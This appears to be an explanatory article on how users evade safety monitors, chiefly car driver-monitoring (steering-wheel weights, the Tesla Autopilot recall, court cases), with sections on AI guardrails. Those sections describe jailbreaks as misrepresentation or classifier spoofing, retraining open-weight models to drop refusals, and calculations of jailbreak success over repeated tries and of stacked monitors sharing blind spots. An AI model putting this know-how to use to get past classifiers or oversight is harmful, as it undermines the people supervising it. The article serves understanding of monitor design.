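# How users defeat safety monitoring in cars and AI products

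## What these monitors measure and how users get round them

A safety monitor checks whether a person is using a product in the way its maker allows. If not, it issues a warning, blocks a request or switches something off. Many cars that can steer themselves along a highway have a monitor for the driver. AI products such as chatbots and image generators have several, which examine what users type, what the model produces and who holds the account. Some users of both try to get past the checks, and some succeed. A monitor can't directly measure what its designers care about, such as attention, intent or age, so it measures something else. Users exploit this weakness when they put a weight on a steering wheel or type a paragraph of invented context into a chat window.

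### Why a car that steers still needs a driver

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
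| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not respond |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

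The important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 3. The chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows that with partial automation (Level 2), the human is still driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Level 3 cars are not widely available to consumers, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, so partial automation is the most that nearly all drivers can buy.

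The human is there to catch what the system misses, and some of the misses are deliberate design choices. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes that killed three people, describes one such choice. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have only ever registered as stationary. Ford chose this because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing is also dangerous. Emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect that system to react to a stopped car at night and at highway speed either, so avoiding a crash in those conditions depends on the driver.

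People are bad at this job. Psychologists have known since studies of radar operators in the 1940s that someone who watches for a rare event gets worse at spotting it over time. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews what this "vigilance decrement" means for drivers. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. One cause is passive fatigue, because concentrating on a task uses up attention even when there is almost nothing to do. Another is mind-wandering, which may be a defence against boredom. One analysis cited in the review found that an advanced system needed the driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours of highway driving. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on than when they drove manually.

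The more reliable an automated driving system is, the harder it is for drivers to stay vigilant, according to *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers. Drivers who know the system's limits and resolve to concentrate still have this problem. Driver monitoring systems are meant to address it. They use sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and they warn or act when the driver is not.

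### What the sensors register

A partly automated car can tell little about its driver from the driving. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) points out that speed carries no information about the driver while cruise control is setting it, and the same is true of lane position once the car is steering. Designers therefore turned to monitoring the driver's body.

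Torque sensors measure small turning forces on the steering wheel to infer that the driver's hands are on it. Touch sensors in the rim respond to contact, even when the driver isn't turning the wheel. Cameras can estimate head pose (which way the face points) or gaze (which way the eyes point). They can also track how often and for how long the eyelids close, which is the usual sign of drowsiness. These signals are not interchangeable. Ford's camera system in the Mach-E monitors for distraction but has no function for detecting drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

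These monitors all rely on proxies, measurable signals that stand in for what the designer wants to know. According to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking; the car can only infer engagement from behaviour. Steering-wheel torque is probably the weakest proxy. After a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB concluded in 2017 that wheel torque was a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

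Gaze is a better proxy for attention, but drivers can watch the road and still hit something in front of them. In the test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. The 28% combines collisions with cars and with garbage bags, and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them hit anything that mattered. But a gaze camera would have classed all 21 drivers as attentive because their eyes were on the road.

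### The layers of an AI product

An AI guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop prohibited uses, and the need for guardrails has grown as models have become more capable. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Because this ability helps both people who defend networks and people who attack them, OpenAI can't simply remove it and has to decide who may use it and for what.

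AI companies use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals that the model learns in training, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection that supports efforts to disrupt attackers. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or prohibited. Some of OpenAI's are "activation classifiers", which use the model's internal activity rather than only the text. Companies can also suspend or ban users under their account rules, and some products check users' ages, which may involve a typed birth date, an identity document, or an estimate based on a person's face or writing.

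None of these layers measures intent either. Trained refusals and text classifiers respond to wording, and a medical student and a poisoner can use identical words to ask how a nerve toxin acts on the body. An account is a proxy for a person, but one person can hold several accounts and a family can share one. A birth date entered in a form doesn't establish the user's age, because anyone can type a false one.

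### Five kinds of evasion

Once a check rests on a proxy, a user can supply the proxy without the thing behind it, or stop the check from working at all. The known methods sort into five kinds:

1. Imitating the signal. A driver fixes a weight to the steering wheel, and the torque sensor registers it as a hand. This is spoofing, and an object that people sell or use for the purpose is a defeat device.
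2. Blocking the sensor. A driver covers the cabin camera, in the hope that the car will carry on without it.
3. Meeting the rule without its purpose. A driver nudges the wheel whenever a reminder appears, then goes back to the phone.
4. Altering the monitor. Someone downloads an AI model whose maker has published its internal parameters, and retrains it until it stops refusing.
5. Misrepresenting who is asking or why. A 14-year-old gives an adult's birth date.

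These categories overlap. A picture of a face in front of a camera both blocks the sensor and imitates a signal. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should block. Jailbreaks often count as misrepresentation, because the user invents a job or a reason. Others are closer to spoofing, because they disguise the request so that a classifier, such as one that screens for weapons questions, labels it harmless.

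Of the five methods, meeting the rule without its purpose is the hardest to stop, because the user does exactly what the product asks. Mueller and colleagues watched it develop by giving 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot relied only on torque sensing at the time, and a driver who ignored its reminders got louder ones, then a slowdown, and then temporarily lost the feature. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and answered them faster, but in the seconds around each alert they looked away from the road more and had both hands off the wheel more often than at the start.

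The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample was only fourteen drivers, twelve of them men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 strikeouts. It is also unclear how much more dangerous the later weeks were. Short lapses are safer than long ones, but they can become so frequent that the attention between them offers little protection. Still, the study shows that drivers can comply better with a monitor over time while doing more of what it is meant to prevent.

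### Evasion, inattention and plain failure

The NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Evasion is narrower than misuse, because the person has to tamper with the monitor or fake the behavior it checks for. A driver who texts until the alert sounds and then puts the phone down has only misused the car, but one who nudges the wheel to silence the alert and keeps texting has also evaded the monitor.

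Monitors also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. A miss is a failure to catch a real problem, such as when a daydreaming driver rests a heavy hand on the wheel and gets no warning, or when a chatbot answers a prohibited question asked in plain words. A false alarm is a warning or refusal given to someone who was doing nothing wrong.

Many Autopilot warnings appear to be false alarms under the hands-on-wheel rule. The volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings, and in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough to register. Those drivers also nudged the wheel, and a torque sensor cannot distinguish their nudges from those of drivers evading the monitor. When a monitor relies on a poor enough proxy, even people who never meant to cheat learn how to get round it.

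A monitor's miss rate, if a company measures it on ordinary users, is a poor guide to how often the monitor will miss people who are trying to evade it, because those people look for cases it misses.

### Three calculations

Start with persistence. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak works with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

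1 − (1 − p)^n

If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts (p = 0.01), the formula gives a user a 63% chance of getting past it at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. If the guardrail lets through only a tenth as many attempts (p = 0.001), the user needs about ten times as many tries for the same odds.

Limiting n helps much more. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the user has about a 5% chance of getting through before then, though opening another account raises that chance. A strikeout limits n in the same way in a car. Real attempts are not independent. p rises for a user who learns from each refusal, but pasting in the same words again may add little to the chance of getting through. Users also share what works. A universal jailbreak, one that works across most prohibited requests in a domain, has to be found only once, so the relevant n may be the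 total number of attempts by all users.

False alarms make it hard to counter these workarounds with a stricter monitor. A monitor that runs a check every 10 seconds runs 360 an hour. If 0.1% of those checks wrongly flag an attentive driver, there will be a false alarm about every two hours and 47 minutes. Somebody who drives for an hour a day would get two or three a week. To get down to one false alarm in 100 hours, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.003%.

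Autopilot in the IIHS study was nowhere near either figure. Its drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with the system on, and alerts that came while a hand was on the wheel averaged about one every six miles, or nearly ten an hour at 60 mph. Some of those drivers were no doubt looking at their phones, so not all of these were false alarms about attention. Still, the frequency of the alerts helps explain why people came to treat them as a chore. A designer who wants fewer complaints can loosen the threshold, but then the system will miss more inattentive drivers. AI companies face the same trade-off on a larger scale. At a million legitimate requests a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean wrongly refusing a thousand of them.

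Adding a second monitor reduces misses only if it catches cases that the first one misses. The share of cases that gets past both is the share the first misses multiplied by the fraction of those that the second also misses. If each monitor misses 10% of cases and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. If half of what gets past the first also gets past the second, the pair misses 5%. If one trick fools both, the pair misses 10%, no better than either monitor alone. A second monitor also adds false alarms. Two monitors that each raise 0.36 an hour will together raise about 0.72, if either can sound the alert and their errors don't overlap.

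A second monitor is useful if it catches cases the first one misses. IIHS recommended in 2020 that cars combine a driver-facing camera with measures such as steering adjustments and how quickly the driver responds to a reminder. That is sound advice against a wheel weight, because the weight doesn't affect a camera and the driver needs a separate trick to defeat it. In an AI product, the benefit of adding a classifier depends largely on whether wording that gets a model to drop its refusal also gets past the classifier. Offline detection can draw on many requests over days, so its misses probably overlap less with those of the model and the classifier. Two monitors can also both miss ordinary inattention. A driver whose mind has wandered may keep both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road, in which case a torque sensor and a gaze camera together catch no more than either does alone.

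## Steering-wheel weights

Steering-wheel weights defeat the cheapest check a car can make on its driver. Electric power steering already measures how hard someone is turning the wheel, so the manufacturer can add a hands-on check in software without paying for another sensor. But a weight, or anything else that pulls on the wheel as a hand would, can pass the check.

### How the steering column registers a hand

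Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020), in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors*, describe a version developed for JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems. The steering column contains a torsion bar, a metal rod that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel at the top and the tyres and the power-steering motor push back at the bottom. A sensor measures the twist, and multiplying it by the bar's stiffness k gives the torque, or turning force, in the bar:

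T_bar = k (θ_wheel − θ_lower)

The two θ terms are the angles of the steering wheel and of the bar's lower end. T_bar isn't quite the driver's own torque, because a steering wheel has mass and takes some force to speed up or slow down. If J is the wheel's moment of inertia and α its angular acceleration, then

T_bar = T_driver − Jα

When the wheel is still, α is zero and the sensor reads the driver's torque directly.

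A hand resting on the steering wheel can be detected because an arm has weight and its muscles are never quite still. Moreillon and colleagues assume that nobody can hold a wheel for long without applying some measurable force, and their recordings from a parked car support this. The signal stayed near zero with hands off and moved clearly away from zero with hands on. On cobblestones, the wheel's shaking swamped the signal from the hand. Their software therefore estimates the torque due to the wheel's inertia (Jα), subtracts it, and compares the result with a threshold set above any error that remains when nobody is touching the wheel. It also waits a moment before reporting that the driver has let go, since a real driver's torque passes through zero every time it changes direction.

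In two tests at 20 km/h, one on cobblestones and one on asphalt with the wheel turning by itself, the system registered a hand within about a tenth of a second and its removal in under two seconds. It made no false detections and missed no hands. But both tests compared a hand with an empty wheel, so they don't show whether the system would mistake a weight for a hand.

A weight attached to the rim also twists the wheel, because gravity pulls on it. In the equation, T_driver stands for any torque applied above the bar, so the reading can't distinguish a forearm from a lump of metal. The weight may even give a cleaner signal, because it never relaxes or changes direction. Better filtering doesn't help much against weights. *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel* (2025) calls traditional torque sensing "less accurate" and proposes a threshold that adapts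 to the road surface, which should mean fewer errors for honest drivers. But a weight produces a real torque, so a system that measures torque more accurately will still count the weight as a hand.

### Touch sensing in the rim

The main alternative to torque sensing is capacitive sensing. *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection* (Kudale and Zhou, 2026), a thesis written with Volvo Cars, describes the usual arrangement as a sensing mat under the surface of the wheel. A hand on or near the mat changes its capacitance, the amount of electric charge it stores at a given voltage. Pulling on the wheel doesn't change the capacitance, so an object that fools a torque sensor won't necessarily fool a mat.

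In their thesis, Kudale and Zhou list gloves, moisture, temperature, hand position, metallic objects and external attachments among the things that can interfere with touch sensing. The last two suggest that some objects could confuse a sensor mat as well, although they treat these as a reliability problem and don't measure how well they work as cheats. Sensitivity is also hard to tune. If it is too low, the driver has to cover a lot of the rim, and if it is too high, the sensor will count a hand that is only close to it. According to *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023), two hands held near the wheel without touching it can raise the signal about as much as a light two-finger touch.

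Manufacturers can combine the two sensors, but how well this catches weights depends on the rule for combining them. The same paper describes a Volkswagen patent in which torque confirms a hand with high confidence and capacitance helps with the remaining cases. This helps drivers in gloves, but a weight still passes if torque alone is enough to count as a hand. Requiring both signals would make the system harder to defeat, but it would also cause a false alarm for every gloved driver whose hands the mat failed to register.

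### Autopilot Buddy and its successors

Tesla owners call the repeated reminders to hold the wheel the "nag". Some made their own weights to silence it, and in 2017 a company began selling one, the $199 Autopilot Buddy. The seller said it was not a hands-off device and only restored the less frequent reminders of earlier Tesla software. NHTSA disagreed, and in its *Consumer Advisory* (2018), dated 19 June, it announced a cease-and-desist letter and quoted the seller's description of the product as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". It gave the company ten days to certify that all US marketing, sales and distribution had ended. NHTSA had authority to act because it treated such accessories as motor vehicle equipment, which it regulates.

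Within months, the company relisted the product on Amazon as a $229 magnetic phone holder, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ relaunches as ‘phone mount’*. In the new listing, the company didn't mention Autopilot and told buyers not to use the holder while the car was moving. Electrek asked NHTSA whether this was enough to get around the ban but had not received an answer when it published the article.

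In July 2023, Amazon took down several listings for steering-wheel weights, and Alibaba removed similar products (Evans, 2023, *Amazon Pulls Steering Wheel Weights Used to Trick Teslas*). Sellers had often advertised the weights as phone holders or as a remedy for shoulder pain.

### The Consumer Reports test

The best-known demonstration came from the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2021). Jake Fisher, who directs its car testing, put a small weight on the steering wheel of a 2020 Tesla Model Y and moved out of the driver's seat, while his colleague Kelly Funkhouser sat in the back. Autopilot then drove the car repeatedly up and down a half-mile lane on a closed track. The car never went above 30 mph, and safety crews stood by.

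Autopilot gave no warning and did not react to the missing hands or the empty seat, even though the seat already had a weight sensor for seat-belt warnings and airbags. The Model Y also had a cabin camera, but at the time it only captured clips around crashes and emergency braking. About a month later, an owner posted photographs of release notes saying that the camera could now detect driver inattention while Autopilot was on.

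The test shows that the monitoring could be defeated, but it involved one car and two expert drivers, so it can't show how often people do this on the road. Consumer Reports also said the test gave no specific insight into the fatal Texas crash that had prompted it. Tesla could have fixed part of the problem with a sensor already in the seat, so the failure looks more like a design choice than a limit of the technology.

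### Detecting the weight

In late 2022, Tesla began targeting the weights themselves with a warning that reads "Hands-on defeat device detected" and tells the driver to remove the object. Tesla North's *Here's Tesla's New Alert Punishing Autopilot Defeat Devices* explains that the system switches off if the driver doesn't comply. Forced switch-offs could lead to strikes, and three strikes removed a driver from the test programme for Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is Tesla's more capable system, which also steers on city streets but is still partial automation.

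Tesla's method for detecting weights isn't public. An obvious one would be to check whether the torque varies over time, as it does with a hand but not with a simple weight. But some people hold the wheel very still, as the IIHS volunteers often did. A detector that treats steady torque as suspicious could wrongly flag the same relaxed drivers who already get needless warnings from the basic check.

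There is little evidence on how well the alert works. The Tesla North article rests on a photograph and a second-hand story about one driver who received a strike. Judging the detector would require knowing what share of weights it catches and how often it flags a real hand. Tesla evidently did not think detection had solved the problem, because eighteen months after the alert appeared, it wrote to California legislators in support of a ban on defeat devices. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1313 (Ashby)* (2024), an analysis of the bill, quotes the company's complaint that manufacturers have to spend resources on detection methods and design changes to combat the devices.

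Cameras have since made weights less effective, because a weight can't imitate a face. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* describes how some owners have responded with fake faces.

### Why drivers do it

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of motives in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. They interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022, averaging well over an hour each. Twenty-one mentioned driving hands-free on Autopilot for longer than the system is meant to allow. Weights were only one way to do this (another was steadying the wheel with the knees), so the number who had used a weight may be well below 21.

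One reason was irritation with the reminders. A driver who clipped on a weight for most trips said that it "negates all the nagging". Another reason was trust, which had usually grown with experience. One man said he rarely held the wheel because he knew Autopilot was safe. Others objected to the check itself. Turning the wheel too firmly to satisfy the sensor can switch the automation off, which one driver considered a hazard. Another said he would rather share the road with someone watching it with no hands on the wheel than with someone holding the wheel and reading email. This is a fair criticism of torque sensing, and the NTSB had made much the same one. It is a much weaker defence of the weight, because the weight also silences the reminders for a driver who has stopped watching.

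Some drivers who used weights thought they were managing the risk. One recalled briefly nodding off after 17 or 18 hours of driving and deciding it was time to take the weight off. Until then, the weight had blocked the reminder that might have alerted him sooner.

The interviews also suggest that people cheat on systems they trust. Only two respondents mentioned driving hands-free with the test version of FSD, which then made frequent mistakes. One driver had counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip, and several described gripping the wheel and never looking away. By August 2026, FSD had a very different reputation among some owners. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of drivers sleeping, playing video games and working on laptops while FSD drives, including one who bragged about beating the camera that tracks his eyes.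 Showing off hardly came up as a motive in the 2022 interviews, where a man who had nodded off said he was embarrassed to admit it. If better automation tempts more drivers to stop supervising it, monitors will have to get stronger as the cars improve. The videos are only suggestive evidence that it does, because people post the stunts they expect others to watch.

In their interview study, Nordhoff and colleagues classify weighting the wheel as a knowing violation, but say they did not systematically investigate why drivers did it or how to prevent it. They also raise the possibility that the hands-on rule is itself an example of designers imposing automation without enough thought for its users, and leave the question to later research.

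Nobody has a reliable figure for how many drivers use weights. Dividing 21 by 103 would not give even a rough estimate, because the respondents were volunteers from Tesla forums and social media, 91% of them men and 30% engineers, who may be unusually willing to experiment. On the other hand, most had access to FSD, which Tesla gave to owners with high safety scores and could take away, so they also had a reason to avoid weights. Police reports are no better, because they mostly record drivers who fell asleep or otherwise drew attention. Tesla could count its defeat-device alerts and the marketplaces could count their sales, and either count would be more useful than extrapolating from the interviews.

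### Prosecuting the driver

On 28 December 2022, traffic police tried to stop a Tesla on the A70 motorway near Bamberg, Germany. The car followed the patrol car at a constant distance at 110 km/h while its driver, leaning back with his eyes closed and his hands off the wheel, ignored their signals and horn. According to the police release reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Tesla driver sleeps in autopilot mode* (2022), the 45-year-old woke after about 15 minutes and showed signs of drug use, and officers found a steering-wheel weight in the footwell. A broadcaster's report in the database's *Driver sleeps at the wheel* (2022) says the chase lasted six kilometres, which would take just over three minutes at that speed, so one of the figures may cover only part of the chase.

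The driver had to give up his licence until a court decided the case, and prosecutors opened an investigation for endangering road traffic. That offence concerns his driving and doesn't depend on the device. The case also provides little evidence about Tesla's new alert, because the police did not report whether the weight had been on the wheel or whether the car had the detection software.

In a more extreme Chinese case, a defendant surnamed Wang switched on his car's partial automation after drinking, used a device that imitates a hand's grip on the wheel, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. China Daily (2026) reports that the car stopped near his destination without crashing, but it was blocking the road and bystanders called the police. Shangbao (2026) explains that the legal question was whether someone who was not physically controlling a car could be guilty of dangerous driving.

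A court in Zhejiang province convicted Wang in September 2025 and sentenced him to criminal detention, a short term in custody, and a fine of 4,000 yuan ($574), according to Caixin Global's *China's top court rules drivers are liable for cars with assistance systems* (2026). On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made the ruling a guiding case, a type of precedent that a former judge quoted by Supreme People's Court Monitor describes as "de facto binding" on similar cases. The court held that an assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). A drunk owner in China can't escape the charge by arguing that the car was driving. The facts were extreme, and the ruling leaves open how courts should treat a sober driver who uses a weight and stays in the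 seat.

### Prosecuting the seller

California made the device itself illegal with SB 1313, which the governor approved on 25 September 2024 (*Senate Bill No. 1313*, 2024, LegiScan copy). The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California DMV's memo *Driver Monitoring Defeat Devices* (2024). It added section 28155 to the California Vehicle Code, which forbids equipping a vehicle with anything designed, marketed or used to interfere with a driver monitoring system. The section also forbids using, buying, possessing, making, selling or advertising a device "specifically designed" for that purpose. Repairers working to the manufacturer's safety standards are exempt, as are changes that disability law requires.

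The first ban depends on how an object is used, so a driver who hangs a homemade weight or a supposed phone mount on the wheel breaks it. The second ban, which covers sellers, seems to require proof of what the product was designed for, and the makers of Autopilot Buddy began hiding their product's purpose in 2018.

The penalties are also small. A breach is an infraction, with maximum fines of $100 for a first offence, $200 for a second and $250 for a third, according to the committee's analysis, before California's surcharges. The relabelled Autopilot Buddy cost $229, more than twice the basic fine for a first offence. Sellers might take the law more seriously if they were charged separately for each sale. For marketplaces such as Amazon, the fine may matter less than the law's clear statement that these products are illegal, which gives them a reason to remove listings without waiting for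 a news story.

It is hard to tell whether these steps have reduced the supply of weights without sales figures from before and after each one. They haven't ended it, since weights were still on large marketplaces five years after NHTSA's letter. In the fact sheet *SB 1313 (Ashby)*, the office of Senator Angelique Ashby, who wrote the California bill, complained that online retailers were still offering them, and Wang had an aftermarket device that Chinese websites call a "self-driving cheat". Removing openly advertised products probably has a modest benefit, deterring drivers who would buy a weight on impulse but wouldn't search for one under a false description or make their own.

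Even a complete ban on such devices would not stop methods that need no equipment. In 2021 tests that the committee's analysis summarises, the motoring organisation AAA had its drivers try to trick wheel-based and camera-based monitors without any devices. They succeeded with both kinds, staying disengaged for an average of about five minutes with the wheel-based systems and two minutes with the cameras.

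## The 2023 Tesla Autopilot recall and the test of its remedy

The drivers in NHTSA's long investigation of Autopilot crashed while satisfying the car's monitor in the ordinary way, and they don't seem to have needed wheel weights to do so. The investigation is therefore much better evidence of a weak monitor than of deliberate evasion.

Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to the chronology in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), NHTSA opened the case on 13 August 2021 to investigate eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. Investigators then studied far more crashes, tested cars themselves and asked the broader question of whether Autopilot's design makes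 drivers worse at supervising it. NHTSA closed the analysis on 25 April 2024.

### The 956 crashes

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, they studied onboard video, event data recorders and logs. The other 510 came from reports that carmakers must file under a federal order. For these, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some.

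The investigators set 489 crashes aside. In many of these, there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off, and 75 involved the test version of FSD. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road. In another 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. The largest group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

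For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in that time. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

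NHTSA found that the drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement, so the monitoring had missed their inattention. A wheel weight would have met the same criteria, and NHTSA did not report whether any of the drivers had one. But tampering isn't needed to explain the misses, because a driver could satisfy the check with an occasional tug on the wheel. NHTSA found the same pattern across every hardware version. One of its examples was a 2023 Model Y that hit a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, two years after Tesla began using the cabin camera to look for inattention.

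Some of the drivers who braked late in the crashes NHTSA investigated may have been watching the road and expecting the car to deal with the hazard, as people apparently did in the test-track experiment. A better attention monitor would have helped those drivers less than the figures suggest.

The sample also includes only crashes. People who hit stationary objects in ordinary cars presumably brake late too, and NHTSA had no matched group of them for comparison, so the 82% figure can't be used to measure how much Autopilot adds to the risk. The agency acknowledged that it did not know the crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes violent enough to fire an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 involved airbags. Tesla's published safety statistics typically count only crashes that set off these devices, so they also leave out most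 collisions. NHTSA based its defect finding more narrowly on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided, and the evidence for that pattern is good.

The accidental switch-offs fit a complaint from drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues that tugging the wheel too firmly cancels the automated steering. Investigators studied 55 of the switch-off crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. At least a few of these drivers were probably only trying to show the car that they were present, though NHTSA did not count how many.

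### Tesla and the other carmakers

NHTSA also sent questions to other makers of partial automation and tried their systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Tesla had paired a weak check on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. The combination was worse than either part alone. A weak check matters less in a car that needs constant correction, because the driver has to stay involved anyway.

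One difference between Autopilot and the other systems that NHTSA tested was how they responded to manual steering. The other systems let the driver steer, then resumed lane centring automatically. When a driver tried to adjust Autopilot's course by hand, the wheel resisted and then Autosteer switched off, so Tesla drivers learned to leave the wheel alone.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", because it suggests that nobody needs to drive and because rivals preferred words such as "assist". *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that a California administrative law judge later reached a similar view, and that Tesla dropped the name in January 2026 to avoid a suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla then sued to reverse the ruling.

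The comparison would be more persuasive if NHTSA had named the other systems and published its results for each. But NHTSA was right to rely on the circumstances of the crashes rather than the number of reports. Teslas send some crash data automatically, while most of the other companies learn about crashes when customers file claims, so a simple count would have made Tesla look worse than it was.

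### A setting that silenced the reminders

During the investigation, NHTSA learned that Tesla had a version of Autopilot with a setting that reduced the hands-on check. Donaldson (2023), the agency's acting chief counsel, wrote to Tesla on 26 July that the setting let people drive for extended periods without a prompt to apply torque to the wheel. He was concerned that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew about it.

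NHTSA sent a special order with the letter, requiring sworn answers by 25 August and threatening fines of up to $26,315 a day. The agency asked how many cars had the setting, how many had it switched on, and why Tesla had put it in customers' cars rather than only in those its engineers drove. It also asked for reports of any crashes or near misses.

Donaldson gave no number of cars, so the letter is poor evidence of how many drivers used the setting. It does raise a problem that better sensors can't solve, because the company that writes the monitor's software can relax the monitoring without having to fool it, as a driver with a wheel weight must. Regulators may find out only afterwards.

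### The five parts of the recall

NHTSA took its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023, and after several meetings Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December. The recall covered every model with any version of Autopilot, a total of 2,031,220 cars. Tesla reported that the controls on Autosteer "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, and estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect. It also said it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the case.

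Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five parts of the update.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which features are on | An optional mode in which one action starts Autopilot, and an accidental override cancels the cruise control along with Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably |
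| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls such as stop signs |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers disengage later in the drive | A one-week suspension after repeated strikeouts |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

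A driver gets a strike toward an Autopilot suspension when a warning escalates or when warnings become frequent, though NHTSA noted that other factors may contribute. After three strikes, the driver gets a strikeout and the car turns Autopilot off. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera, the driver loses Autopilot for a week. On this description, a driver could get nine or fifteen strikes before being suspended.

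This policy is lenient, but it is still a real change. Strikeouts existed before the recall, as in the IIHS study, but now they add up to a penalty that lasts longer than a drive. A week without the feature is much harder to ignore than a few minutes without it.

The recall did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla describes Autosteer as meant for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic, but drivers could still use it elsewhere, under stricter checks. Years earlier, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better. Five replied, and the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained at a public hearing that Tesla had ignored the request. Restricting the roads would have removed some of the risk without the car having to judge whether the driver was paying attention. It would also have taken away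 something owners liked and used. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, states that the recall doesn't disable Autosteer or the features that depend on it.

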